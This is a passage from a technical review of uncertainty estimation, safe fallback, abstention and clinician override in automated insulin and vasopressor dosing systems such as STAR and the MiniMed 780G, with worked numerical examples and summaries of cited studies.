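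A Bayesian model avoids this particular mistake by starting with a range of plausible parameter values, the prior, and narrowing it as data arrive. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for the data, then

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad p(s' \mid s,a,D) = \int p(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

The second formula averages the prediction for the next state $s'$ over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value is given the data. If the prior treats every mortality rate as equally likely, a treatment with no deaths among ten patients has an estimated mortality rate of 8.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. For a treatment with 225 deaths among 1,000 patients, the estimate is 22.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. These standard deviations are trustworthy only if the equations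 are roughly right and the prior doesn't exclude the true parameter values.

Conformal intervals take the spread from past mistakes and don't assume that errors follow a normal distribution. The designers set aside $n$ cases that the model was not trained on and calculate each error $e_i$ as predicted minus measured glucose. To limit the chance of a low to $\alpha$, they sort the errors and take

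$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest } e_i, \qquad \text{lower bound} = \hat G - q$$

where $\hat G$ is the new prediction and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If that is 1.9 mmol/L, the planner may give 2.7 units. In at least 95 percent of new cases, glucose will end at or above the bound, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones.

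That condition is harder to meet in planning than in forecasting, because past cases reveal the model's error only at the doses clinicians chose, not at those the planner would choose. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If one patient in ten is unstable, a bound that holds for 98 percent of stable patients and 68 percent of unstable ones still holds for 95 percent overall.

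| Method | Patient variability | Model uncertainty | Bias from hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that predicts a spread | Yes | No | No |
| Ensemble | Only if each model predicts a spread | Partly, where the models disagree | No, if all the models learn from the same kind of records |
| Bayesian model | Yes | Yes, for the equations the designers chose | Only if the designers include the hidden factor and make assumptions about it |
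| Conformal interval | Yes, mixed with model error | Yes, but not separately | No |

### Pessimistic and robust planning

Pessimistic planning subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each predicted value:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\mu(a) - \beta\,\hat\sigma(a)$$

Here $\hat\mu(a)$ is the predicted value of treatment $a$, $\hat\sigma(a)$ is the model's uncertainty about it, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the planner is. In a plan with several steps, the planner can make the same subtraction at every step, which discourages it from moving the simulated patient into states with little data.

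The size of $\beta$ can change which treatment the planner chooses. With the Bayesian estimates above, the rare treatment has a predicted survival of 91.7 percent and the common one 77.4 percent, although they are equally good. With $\beta = 2$, their scores are 76.3 and 74.8, so the planner still chooses the rare treatment, whose good record was luck. With $\beta = 3$, the scores are 68.7 and 73.5, and it chooses the common one. A large enough predicted benefit outweighs this subtraction, as it does the penalties described earlier.

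Robust planning considers a set $M$ of possible models and chooses the treatment with the best worst case:

$$\max_a \; \min_{m \in M} \; E_m[G \mid a]$$

where $G$ is the total reward. If treatment X gives 84 percent survival under one model and 60 percent under another, while Y gives 71 and 69, X has the better average but a robust planner chooses Y. A chance limit can be robust too, if it has to hold under every model in the set. For the five insulin models, the strictest is the one in which a unit lowers glucose by 1.9, and it allows 2.3 units.

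A robust planner can also guard against errors that don't show up as disagreement in the data, if its designers anticipate them. If they add a model in which feeding has stopped and glucose ends 2 mmol/L lower, the permitted dose falls to just under 1.6 units. That dose is safe if feeding has stopped, but if feeding continues, glucose settles at about 7.6 mmol/L on average, compared with 5.65 after the 2.9-unit dose. Giving the controller data on whether the patient is being fed would avoid this trade-off.

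### STAR, a chance limit in daily use

STAR (Stochastic Targeted) is a system for controlling glucose in intensive care, where severe illness often makes the body resistant to insulin. It runs on a tablet and recommends insulin and nutrition. Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand and a hospital in Gyula, Hungary, have used it as standard care since 2011.

*Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (Evans, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) describes how STAR chooses a treatment. The software uses a physiological model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. The model's key quantity is insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly insulin lowers this patient's glucose. For each hour, the software finds the insulin sensitivity with which the model reproduces the recent glucose readings.

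A separate statistical model, built from earlier patients, forecasts the range of insulin sensitivity over the next one to three hours. The most likely forecast is little change, but the range can be wide. The software runs each possible treatment through the physiological model using the high and low ends of that range. High sensitivity produces the lowest glucose, so the 95th percentile of sensitivity gives the 5th percentile of predicted glucose. In the pilot, STAR kept that 5th percentile at or above 4.0 mmol/L for one-hour intervals and aimed for 4.4 mmol/L for longer ones. Within this limit, it chose the treatment whose predicted glucose range best overlapped the target range.

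STAR combines the chance limit with rules that don't depend on the forecast. It can raise insulin by at most 3 units from one treatment to the next, and normally gives no more than 6 units an hour. When staff turn off the patient's feeding, STAR stops any extra insulin infusion and requires another reading within two hours. This rule covers the stopped-feeding error in the insulin example if someone enters the change. STAR also stops background insulin if a reading is more than 1 mmol/L below the bottom of the earlier forecast, whatever the cause.

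The pilot covered seven sets of patient data over 660 hours. Glucose never fell below 3.5, and 4.2 percent of readings were below 4.0. The paper's summary puts readings below 4.4, the limit for two- and three-hour intervals, at 4.5 percent, but its results table puts them at 8.0 percent. If the higher figure is correct, lows were more common than the limit allows.

*Safety, efficacy and clinical generalization of the STAR protocol* (Stewart, Pretty and colleagues, 2016) later analysed STAR's routine use at both hospitals, with a blood glucose target of 4.4 to 8.0 mmol/L and a 5 percent limit on the risk of falling below 4.4. It compared STAR with SPRINT, the paper-based protocol Christchurch had used before, which aimed for lower glucose.

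| | SPRINT, Christchurch | STAR, Christchurch | STAR, Gyula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 292 | 267 | 47 |
| Median share of time between 4.4 and 8.0 | 93.0% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| Share of all time below 4.4 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Patients with glucose below 4.0 at some point | 62.0% | 26.3% | 53.2% |
| Patients with glucose below 2.2 at some point | 1 (0.3%) | 4 (1.5%) | 2 (4.3%) |

Time below 4.4 was well under 5 percent at both hospitals. The share of patients who had a low at some point was much higher because the limit applies to each treatment separately. Christchurch patients had a median of 13.6 readings a day, so if every treatment carried the full 5 percent risk, a typical patient there would have a reading below 4.4 about every day and a half.

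In all six patients with severe lows, glucose fell outside STAR's forecast range. Stewart and colleagues calculate that each patient's insulin sensitivity had reached roughly the 99th percentile, and consider the number of cases about right for such rare events. That is reasonable, but it also means that the 5 percent limit did not control how far glucose fell in those cases. The team links severe lows in Christchurch to high fixed feeding rates, which require a lot of insulin. With that much insulin in the body, a small rise in sensitivity has a large effect.

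The comparison is limited because it is retrospective and the two Christchurch groups were treated years apart. The analysis also left out 15 Christchurch episodes in which patients received more than 120 percent of their feeding target, although high feeding was the condition linked to severe lows. It excluded another 225 of the 625 Christchurch episodes because clinicians had chosen a different glucose target. However, staff followed the insulin recommendation unchanged 99.5 percent of the time, so the results reflect STAR's choices rather than frequent corrections by nurses.

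Good glucose control also doesn't prove that patients do better. STAR's target range is almost the same as the 4.4 to 7.7 mmol/L range that US guidance advises against for insulin infusions. The guidance prefers 7.8 to 11.1 mmol/L because of the risk of low blood glucose, according to *Beyond blood glucose targets*, a study of French intensive-care units. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023), a randomised trial in patients who did not receive early intravenous feeding, found that tight control changed neither mortality nor the time patients needed intensive care. The trial did not test STAR, but it weakens the case for accepting any extra risk to reach a low target.

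### Forecasts that are too narrow or too wide

STAR's original forecast used one statistical model for all patients at all times, but a patient's insulin sensitivity varies most soon after arrival. In *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes*, Thomas, Pretty and colleagues (2014) found that median insulin sensitivity rose by 42 percent from the first six hours of treatment to the next six, and that its hour-to-hour changes became smaller. *Daily Evolution of Insulin Sensitivity Variability with Respect to Diagnosis* also reports that variability is greatest on the first day, and that cardiac patients have the highest overall risk of variability.

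Thomas and colleagues simulated the first 18 hours of care for 287 virtual patients. With the general forecast, 5.5 percent of glucose readings fell below 4.4 mmol/L, slightly more than the limit allows. A forecast built specifically for those hours had a wider range and reduced this to 4.4 percent. Median glucose rose only from 6.3 to 6.5 mmol/L. The team built the new forecast from the same patients it used for the simulation, so the improvement may be smaller in new patients.

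The general forecast was too wide for stable patients. *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a forecast that also uses the previous hour's insulin sensitivity. A patient whose sensitivity has just changed little tends to stay stable, while one whose sensitivity has just jumped is more likely to change again. The study tested both forecasts on 681 treatment episodes, always on patients whose data had been left out of the fitting.

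The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90 percent of outcomes. Both forecasts passed this usual check, with about 91 percent for the old one and 90 percent for the new one. But the new range was narrower about 70 percent of the time, typically by 15 to 24 percent, and wider the rest of the time. So the old range was right on average, but too wide for most hours and too narrow for others.

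In simulation, the new forecast raised the median insulin rate from 2.5 to 3.0 units an hour. The share of glucose readings between 4.4 and 6.5 rose from 56 to 61 percent, and the share below 4.4 stayed at 2 percent. The better estimate of the spread therefore tightened control, but 11 virtual patients had a severe low with either forecast. By 2020, Christchurch had adopted the new version as standard care, according to an abstract by the same group in *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine 2020* (2020).

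### Uncertainty in sepsis systems

STAR can compare its forecast with a new glucose reading within hours. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, which can be observed only once per patient, so researchers have estimated uncertainty from old records.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) used the bootstrap to put confidence bounds on the value of 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in each of 200 patient states. Their system rejects treatments that are worse than the best one with 99 percent confidence and marks those that never occur in the data. It shows a range of acceptable treatments instead of a single dose, so a clinician can see when several doses are about equally good.

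Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, added known physiology. Their cardiovascular model treats the arteries as a resistance $R$ and an elastic reservoir with capacitance $C$. Mean blood pressure depends on the volume of blood per heartbeat $SV$, the heart rate $F$ and the resistance:

$$P_{\text{mean}} = \frac{SV \cdot F \cdot R}{60}$$

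Low blood pressure can come from the heart pumping too little blood per beat, which may call for fluid, or from low resistance in the blood vessels, which calls for a vasopressor. The system estimates these hidden quantities from the patient's history and gives them to a model-free learning method as part of the patient state.

The equations don't remove all of the ambiguity. If $SV$ and $C$ double while $R$ halves, the model's highest, lowest and mean blood pressures stay the same, so pressure and heart rate at one moment can't show which set of values produced them. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that not every hidden quantity can be identified, and use fixed baselines and the treatment history to narrow the possibilities.

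The team used distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the range of possible outcomes for each treatment, not just the average. The width of that range reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, while disagreement among the models in a bootstrap ensemble reflects model uncertainty. As patients approached death, their predicted outcomes became more certain but the models disagreed more, a difference that a single uncertainty score would have hidden. The models disagreed more because few patients in the data were in such states and they had reached them in many different ways.

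The system gives each treatment a preference score that combines its predicted value, how likely clinicians would be to choose it, and a deduction for model uncertainty. Users can change the weight of each component. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that the resulting policy would improve patients' outcomes.

Later work has not settled how to use such estimates. Qin and colleagues use an ensemble in their 2025 system for synthetic patients with no particular disease. Five networks estimate the value of each treatment, and the system asks an expert when

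$$\tanh\Big(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a| + \epsilon}\Big) > 0.2$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the average and standard deviation of the five estimates for treatment $a$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the average makes this measure depend on where the reward scale starts. If a treatment's value is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the system asks for help. If the designers add 2 points to the value of every treatment, the ranking and the disagreement stay the same, but the ratio halves and the system no longer asks. The formula also doesn't apply to the policy the team prefers, which has no ensemble and uses a measure based on the variance of the patient state instead.

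In their 2026 review, Fan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty over whole patient trajectories as one requirement for planning. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time. Calibration at each step is not enough for a long plan, because risks accumulate.

### Why pessimism doesn't make planning safe

Pessimism guards against overestimates that come from too little data, but not against errors that the data strongly support. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, the records showed survival of 66.4 percent with a helpful drug and 82 percent without it, each among 500 patients, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7 percentage points. A pessimistic planner subtracts slightly more from the drug's already lower score, so it withholds the drug whatever the value of $\beta$. The models in an ensemble trained on random samples of these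 records would almost all score the drug lower too, since the gap is nearly six times its standard error.

The study by Liu, Greenstein and colleagues shows the same problem in real records. Their system rated 69.9 percent of clinicians' treatment choices as worse than its own, with 99 percent confidence. The confidence level accounts for chance errors in the estimates but not for confounding, which the team found to bias such systems towards too little treatment.

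To reduce this bias, the team grouped patients by combinations of readings that were closely related to treatment and outcome. Vasopressor doses then varied less within each group, which suggests that the groups captured more of what clinicians had considered. Some bias probably remained, because the system estimated about the same value for clinicians' actual practice as for giving every patient no vasopressors and minimal fluid, which is hard to believe for patients in septic shock.

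Confounding can also push a system towards too much treatment. The method of Nanayakkara and colleagues consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave the drugs only about 40 percent of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. To test whether this was an accident of training, the team required various shares of the ensemble to agree before recommending vasopressors, and the results were similar. But the records didn't show when families and doctors had decided to stop intensive treatment. Such a decision leads to both less vasopressor use and death, so withholding the drugs can appear to cause death. Every model in the ensemble learned from these records, so their agreement can't rule out this error.

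Robust planning can account for confounding if the designers drop the assumption that treated and untreated patients were alike. In the same drug example, the records show 168 deaths among the 500 treated patients but can't show how many of the other 500 would have died with the drug. Treating everyone could therefore lead to anything from 168 to 668 deaths per 1,000 patients, and treating no one to anything from 90 to 590. These ranges contain the true figures, 240 with treatment and 300 without, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better. A planner that chooses the option with the best worst case would still withhold the drug, because 590 is less than 668. Tighter ranges require an assumption about how strong the confounding could be, which can't be checked against the records.

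Caution can lead to undertreatment. Pessimistic planning favours treatments that clinicians gave often, even if they gave them too often or at too low a dose. With insulin, giving too little is usually safer over the next hour or two than giving too much. In septic shock, withholding a vasopressor can be as dangerous as giving too much, so a planner has no safe default dose.

Designers can reveal the risk of undertreatment by setting limits on both undertreatment and overtreatment. Suppose the insulin planner must also keep the chance that glucose stays above 10 mmol/L under 5 percent. With a forecast standard deviation of 1.0, any dose between 1.1 and 2.9 units meets both limits. With a standard deviation of 2.0, avoiding high glucose takes at least 2.2 units and avoiding low glucose allows at most 1.8. No dose meets both limits, so a clinician has to decide which risk to accept or measure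 again sooner. A planner with only the limit on low glucose would give 1.8 units without any sign of a problem.

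## When the system should stop and hand over control

When no dose keeps the risks of both high and low glucose within their limits, an insulin planner can pass the decision to a person instead of selecting a dose. This is called abstention. If an advisory system abstains, the clinician decides without its advice. In a closed-loop system, the pump is already running, so the designers also have to decide what it delivers until someone takes over.

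### How automatic control starts and ends

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers terms for describing how automatic control starts and stops. Entrance criteria are the information a device needs about the patient and its own state before automatic control begins. For an insulin controller, they might include confirmation that the sensor is working and a record of recent doses. Exit criteria are the conditions for ending automatic control and the information the device must then give the user. Fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control.

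In a handover, the system detects a problem and gives up control, so it can only respond to faults that the designers anticipated. A person can also decide to override the system, but this depends on someone noticing that something is wrong.

### Sensor faults and unfamiliar patients

Software can easily detect when a sensor stops sending data. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump can enter a limited mode after more than 20 minutes without glucose data, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*.

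A sensor that keeps sending wrong values is more dangerous than one that stops sending them. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, a trial with 18 participants, describes a sensor that read 75 to 175 mg/dL below the finger-stick value on two consecutive scheduled checks. If true glucose is 250 mg/dL and the sensor reads 100, the controller withholds insulin that the patient needs. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, recommend rejecting readings that are implausible or change implausibly fast. A steady false reading of 100 passes both tests, so only a second measurement can reveal the error.

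A patient unlike those in the training data can also pass simple range checks, because each reading may be ordinary while the combination is not. One way to detect this is to measure the patient's distance from the training data:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's list of readings, $\mu$ is the average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how the readings vary together. Suppose two blood tests of kidney function have a correlation of 0.8. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average on both tests has a $D^2$ of 2.5, while a patient 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a $D^2$ of 22.5. If the data are normally distributed, only 1 percent of patients exceed 9.2, so the system would abstain for the second patient.

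The system has to repeat this check during treatment, because its own doses can move the patient into unfamiliar states. Frost and colleagues suspect that such states made errors compound in their simulated diabetes trial, but they did not test this. The check cannot flag a patient who is unusual in a way that the record leaves out.

### A running check of forecast error

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects a misfit during treatment by adding up forecast errors in the same direction until they cross a threshold. To detect glucose that keeps coming in lower than predicted, the software calculates

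$$z_t = \frac{\hat G_t - G_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k\big)$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the forecast, $G_t$ the reading and $\sigma_t$ the expected size of the error. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, lets small errors drain away. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. With a threshold of 4, errors of 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.9, 0.9 and 1.7 give sums of 0.3, 1.3, 2.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 5.0. The sixth reading triggers the alarm, although no single error reached 2. A second sum with the sign reversed detects glucose that keeps coming in too high.

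A low threshold detects a misfit sooner but causes more false alarms. The following averages assume a reading every five minutes, independent and normally distributed errors, and a misfit that shifts every error by one standard deviation:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the misfit |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 2 | 3 hours | 22 minutes |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 28 hours | 42 minutes |
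| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 3 days | 52 minutes |
| CUSUM, threshold 8 | 2 months | 82 minutes |
| Any single error above 3 | 2.6 days | 3.7 hours |

Measuring less often slows detection. At 13.6 readings a day, the median for STAR patients in Christchurch, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 25 days, but detecting the misfit takes 15 hours.

Real glucose forecast errors are not independent. If one forecast is too high, the next one probably is too, so false alarms are more common than in the table. Controllers such as the Bern system also correct their estimate of the patient's state after every reading, which can keep the next forecast accurate even when the model is wrong. Comparing each reading with a forecast made an hour earlier reveals more of the model's error, but forecasts that overlap in time have even more similar errors.

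Designers can ease the trade-off by using two thresholds. Crossing the lower one could reduce the maximum dose and prompt a finger-stick test, and only crossing the higher one would end automatic control.

*Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, an interview study, describes a problem that such a check might catch. When some users became more active, their pumps kept dosing insulin for their previous activity level, and their glucose could fall too low several times a day. Health staff advised them to switch to manual mode until the pump had adapted. People used to automatic control could find that difficult.

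### A dose at its limit without effect

If a pump has delivered its maximum dose for longer than expected and the patient has not responded, the dose may not be reaching the patient, for example because an insulin tube is blocked. Or the patient may need a different treatment, for example because they are bleeding while on a vasopressor. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* describes the reverse case, in which a patient in shock stops responding to automated fluid and may need a vasopressor. A controller that can adjust only one treatment cannot make that switch. The FDA recommends that the device alert the user when it stays at its maximum rate without reaching its goal.

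Continuing automatic control while the pump is at its limit can also cause an overdose later. A proportional-integral-derivative controller adds up past errors, and the total keeps growing during this time. If blood pressure stays 10 mm Hg below target for 20 minutes, the total reaches 200 mm Hg-minutes. If the pressure then rises to 10 mm Hg above target, the total takes another 20 minutes to return to zero and pushes the dose up until it does. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by freezing the total while the pump is at its limit.

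### Why no default is neutral

Stopping insulin is the right response when glucose is about to fall too low, but it soon becomes dangerous. *Infusion‐Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome* explains that pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, so an interruption can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis within hours. Without enough insulin, the body breaks down fat into acids called ketones, which build up in the blood. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* studied 306 admissions to a Norwegian hospital and attributes 24 of them to pump failure. Only six admissions involved automated systems, and pump failure caused three of those. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, which is older, requires only that a user can safely stop automatic control for at least 15 minutes, enough to replace a sensor or cartridge.

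Most insulin systems keep delivering background insulin when automated control stops. In its limited mode, the Omnipod 5 uses the lower of two rates, the one it has learned and the one programmed in advance. This protects against low glucose but gives too little insulin to someone whose needs have risen.

Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, examined how well preset basal rates suit their users. They removed likely meal effects from about 45 days of glucose data for each of 12 adults and measured how glucose changed in each hour of the day. They counted a basal rate as incorrect if glucose changed at all, so their finding that 286 of 288 hourly values indicated an incorrect rate is misleading. The range of hourly changes is more informative, from a fall of 25.5 mg/dL to a rise of 46 mg/dL. A person who starts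 at 120 mg/dL would reach 70 in about two hours if glucose kept falling that fast, or 180 in about 80 minutes if it kept rising that fast.

Holding a vasopressor at its current rate avoids a sudden loss of blood pressure support, but the right rate can change within minutes. Too low a rate leaves organs short of blood, and too high a rate can raise blood pressure dangerously.

Staff know the fixed protocol, but returning to it discards what the system has learned about the patient. The patient described earlier who clears a drug twice as fast as usual would go back to the standard dose and receive half the intended exposure. Manual adjustment also has errors. Felippe and colleagues cite observational data in which patients on noradrenaline infusions spent about half the time outside their target range.

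### How often insulin systems leave automatic mode

The most detailed figures are for Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, which adjusts background insulin and gives correction doses automatically. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports the pivotal trial, and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users in daily life. Nally, Sherr and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Medtronic, report a three-month test with a newer sensor in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*.

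| Group | Exits from automatic mode per week | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial, adolescents and adults | 1.2 | Over 94% |
| Users in daily life | 0.9 | 94.1% |
| Newer sensor, ages 7 to 17 | 0.9 | Over 93% |
| Newer sensor, ages 18 to 80 | 0.6 | Over 96% |

In daily life, users started slightly more exits (0.5 a week) than the system did (0.4). In the pivotal trial, the most common reasons were that the user had switched off automatic mode or had not calibrated the sensor. About a quarter of those exits happened overnight, when the wearer may sleep through an alert.

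Exits are infrequent but may last a long time. In daily life, users spent 5.9 percent of their time, or about ten hours a week, outside automatic mode. With 0.9 exits a week, that averages 11 hours per exit. A few people who switched automatic mode off for days could account for much of this average, but the fallback settings still matter for more than a few minutes.

One participant in the study by Nally and colleagues did not replace an expired sensor for about 12 hours, developed ketoacidosis and needed emergency care. The participant recovered fully, and the researchers judged the event unrelated to the device. But an expired sensor is a common reason for leaving automatic mode, and in this case nobody restored automatic control in time.

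*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials, attributes cases of ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, not to the algorithm. Knowing the cause is useful for improving the algorithm, but a child with a blocked tube still isn't getting insulin.

More time in automatic mode doesn't rule out such failures. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* reports that children using the Omnipod 5 spent a median of 97.1 percent of the time in automatic mode. About a third of them had episodes of high glucose with raised ketones, 52 in total. The researchers judged 20 of these related to the device and another 23 possibly related.

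### A lost blood pressure signal

Suppose a closed-loop pump is giving noradrenaline at 0.20 µg/kg/min to a patient with a mean blood pressure of 70 mm Hg when the arterial line stops sending a signal. The device can keep using the last reading for a few seconds, but Felippe and colleagues warn against doing so for longer, because an old value makes the patient look stable. The device should also freeze its total of past errors to prevent windup.

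If the signal does not return within, say, 15 seconds, the device sounds an alarm and enters fallback mode. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device keeps giving the drug at a predetermined level. The average rate over the last ten minutes is probably a better choice than the last rate, since a failing line may have read falsely low and caused an unnecessary increase. If the device has an arm cuff, it can also start a measurement with it.

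The screen should show the nurse why automatic control ended, the rate the pump is now delivering, how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and how to fix the fault. When she restarts automatic control, the device should prompt her to enter any drugs she gave in the meantime. Otherwise, if an extra dose has temporarily raised the patient's blood pressure, the device might cut the infusion, and the pressure would then drop when the dose wore off.

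The time she has to act depends on how fast the pressure is falling and how long a new dose takes to work:

$$T = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{v} - d$$

Here $P$ is the current pressure, $P_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable pressure, $v$ the rate of fall and $d$ the delay before the drug takes effect. Felippe and colleagues put this delay at three to five minutes for a change in the noradrenaline infusion. If the lowest acceptable pressure is 55 mm Hg and the pressure falls by 1 mm Hg a minute, she has 10 to 12 minutes. If it falls by 3 mm Hg a minute, she has at most two minutes and possibly none. According to the same review, clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, even when no signal has been lost.

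Stopping the pump would be worse. Suppose the patient's pressure without the drug is 50, and the drug's effect fades exponentially with a time constant of three minutes. The pressure then falls to 55 after about four minutes, which is roughly how long a restarted infusion takes to work. Holding the rate is therefore the better default here, but it leaves enough time only if the patient is fairly stable.

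In an early system that relied on an arm cuff, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the measurements.

### Steady pressure and a rising dose

A controller that works well can hide the fact that a patient is getting worse. It keeps blood pressure on target by raising the dose, so the low-pressure alarm stays silent. Suppose each 0.01 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline raises pressure by 1 mm Hg, the target is 70, and the pump's limit is 0.30:

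| Pressure without the drug | Dose from the controller | Pressure with the controller | Pressure at a fixed dose of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 70 | 70 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 70 | 65 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 70 | 60 |
| 35 | 0.30 (limit) | 65 | 55 |

If the alarm is set to sound below 65, it sounds under the fixed infusion when the patient's unsupported pressure drops below 45. Under the controller, it does not sound until the unsupported pressure drops below 35, when the dose has already reached its limit and the controller cannot compensate any further.

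The patient in the third row also faces a greater risk if the signal fails. If the fallback rate is still the original 0.20, the pressure will fall from 70 to 60 just as the monitor stops showing it. The fallback rate therefore has to follow the patient's recent needs.

The FDA describes this kind of hidden deterioration and recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. An alarm for a 25 percent rise in dose would sound at the point shown in the second row of the table, while pressure is still 70. It would also sound during harmless temporary increases, so designers face the same trade-off as with forecast errors.

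In diabetes, a falling insulin dose can be a warning sign. *Risks and Benefits of SGLT-2 Inhibitors for Type 1 Diabetes Patients* cites a 23-year-old woman who used a MiniMed 780G, an automated insulin pump, and started taking empagliflozin to lose weight. The drug lowers glucose by making the kidneys excrete it. Her total daily insulin fell by 49 percent, and she developed ketoacidosis two weeks after starting the drug. The controller probably reduced insulin because her glucose was lower, but her body still needed insulin to suppress ketones, which the sensor does not measure. An alarm for an unusual drop in daily insulin could have given an earlier warning.

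### Offering several treatments or deferring to a clinician

An advisory system doesn't have to choose between giving one answer and abstaining. A set-valued recommendation offers every treatment whose predicted value is close to the best:

$$\{a : \hat Q(s,a) \ge \max_b \hat Q(s,b) - \varepsilon\}$$

If four doses have predicted survival of 80, 79, 78.5 and 71 percent and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 2 points, the system shows the first three. The clinician can choose among them using information the system lacks. If the doses shown range from no drug to the highest dose, the system is in effect abstaining.

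Small losses can add up over a course of treatment. The predicted value of each dose usually assumes that all later treatment choices will be the best ones. If the clinician picks an option 2 points below the best at each of three decisions, the total loss can reach 6 points, even though each choice is within the tolerance.

The sepsis system by Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, described earlier, builds its set of treatment options from statistical confidence instead of a fixed tolerance. That set excluded about 70 percent of the treatments clinicians chose, so offering several options does not by itself prevent disagreement.

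Learned deferral determines who should decide for a particular patient. The system estimates its own expected error and the clinician's, and defers when the clinician's is lower by more than a penalty for asking. By contrast, the system by Qin and colleagues asks an expert when its models disagree by more than a fixed threshold, whether or not the expert is likely to do better.

The difference matters when a case is hard for everyone. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into these groups:

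| Patients | System's estimate | System's error rate | Clinician's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Confident | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | Uncertain | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | Uncertain | 40% | 50% |

The system alone makes 115 errors and the clinician alone makes 140. Deferring all 300 uncertain cases leaves 105 errors. An ideal learned rule defers only the group of 200, which leaves 95.

For treatment decisions, designers would have to estimate these error rates from old records, so confounding in those records can bias a learned rule. Clinicians' error rates may also change once the system is in use. If clinicians who have not been following the patients take over and err in 25 percent of the deferred cases instead of 10 percent, the learned rule leads to 125 errors, more than the system would have made alone.

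## Clinician override and what it can be relied on to catch

When a system is confident and wrong, it won't hand over control, so a clinician has to override it. An override can take four forms, and each requires the screen or the pump to do something different.

### Four forms of override

Declining advice is the simplest form of override, because an advisory system does nothing until someone accepts its recommendation. The screen should show which readings the recommendation is based on and how old they are. Otherwise the clinician can't tell whether the software has used a blood test that came back ten minutes ago. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* describes LOGIC-Insulin, software that advises intensive-care nurses on the insulin dose and on when to take the next blood sample. It displays alarms for sampling times, low glucose and mistakes in the nutrition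 data, and nurses and physicians can overrule its advice.

When a clinician accepts a recommended treatment but changes the dose, the software needs an accurate record of what the patient received. Suppose it recommends 6 units of insulin an hour, the nurse gives 3, and the record still shows 6. Glucose then falls less than expected from 6 units an hour. A system like STAR, which infers insulin sensitivity from recent insulin doses and glucose readings, would estimate the patient's sensitivity at roughly half its true value. It could then recommend about twice the right dose.

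To pause automation, staff need a control they can reach quickly and a clear display of the rate the pump will deliver during the pause. Choosing that rate is as difficult as choosing a fallback mode. The device should also remind staff that automation is off, so that a pause meant to last ten minutes doesn't last all night.

Changing the target keeps the automation running toward a different goal, such as a higher blood pressure for a patient with arterial spasm. In a closed loop, this is often the only override that lasts. If a nurse lowers a vasopressor dose by hand but leaves the target at 70 mm Hg, the controller will raise the dose again as soon as pressure drops below 70. The screen should show the current target, who set it and when it expires, because a forgotten target affects every later dose.

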